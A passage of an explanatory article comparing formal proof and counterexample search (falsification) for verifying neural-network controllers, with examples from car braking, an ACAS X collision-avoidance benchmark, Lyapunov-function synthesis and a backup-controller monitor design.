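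*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. For example, the model could allow the brakes to slow the car by anything from 6 to 9 metres per second every second. A proof would then hold for every value in that range, whereas a falsifier could only sample some of them. This is an advantage over testing, but wide ranges enlarge the over-approximation and make a proof harder to find. The one contest benchmark with a disturbance in its equations of motion, a simple car model, limits that disturbance to 0.0001. Widening a range also doesn't account for anything the model leaves out, such as a cyclist.

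Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for models that are occasionally wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and ten steps a second, this lower bound is 95 per cent for a 5-second manoeuvre. For an hour's drive it is practically zero, so it guarantees nothing useful.

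The gap between model and reality affects both proofs and simulated tests, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer testing. But a proof usually requires a simpler model, which may leave out the camera, the tyres or other drivers' reactions. The engineer therefore has to choose between complete coverage of a simple model and partial coverage of a detailed one. Mistakes are also easier to discover in a counterexample than in a proof, because the engineer can often try a counterexample on a track, while no single track run can confirm a proof.

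### Using both

Refuting a requirement is usually much quicker than proving one, so it makes sense to look for a counterexample first. CORA and DryVR simulate random runs before attempting a proof, and CROWN-Reach includes a sampling-based falsifier. If none of the runs fails, the tool tries to prove the requirement, splitting the initial states where necessary. FReaK reverses the order, using reachability analysis of a surrogate model to find inputs worth simulating.

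A counterexample may reveal a fault in the requirement rather than the controller. In one contest benchmark, a neural collision-avoidance system based on ACAS X must keep two aircraft more than 100 feet apart in altitude for ten seconds. One aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other and is descending towards it. CORA and CROWN-Reach got the same results under two assumptions about the pilot.

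| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot accelerates by the middle permitted amount | Pilot makes the worst permitted choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

Under the benchmark's equations, no controller could pass at a descent rate of 25.5 feet per second, so retraining the network cannot help. From 129 feet above, a pilot who immediately pulls up as hard as the rules allow is 108.9 feet above after one second and 99.5 feet after two. At that point the aircraft are still 23 seconds from meeting horizontally, so they are not about to collide. Given this counterexample, an engineer could restrict the permitted descent rates, or require vertical separation only when the aircraft are also close horizontally, and then attempt the proof again.

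Counterexamples can also help construct a proof that covers runs of any length. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe a method that looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its resting state, so a system that starts below some level of it stays below that level. The method fits a candidate function to simulated runs, and a solver then searches for a state at which the candidate fails to fall. If the solver finds one, the method adds a run from that state and fits the function again. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the proof is complete.

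When a system is too large to prove as a whole, engineers can prove a small part that protects the rest. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler backup. A monitor checks a few steps ahead and switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. The proof only has to cover the backup and the switching rule, and falsification can test the advanced controller. In a car, however, the monitor must know where the obstacles are. If it gets their positions from the same camera network as the advanced controller, an obstacle the network misses will not trigger the backup.
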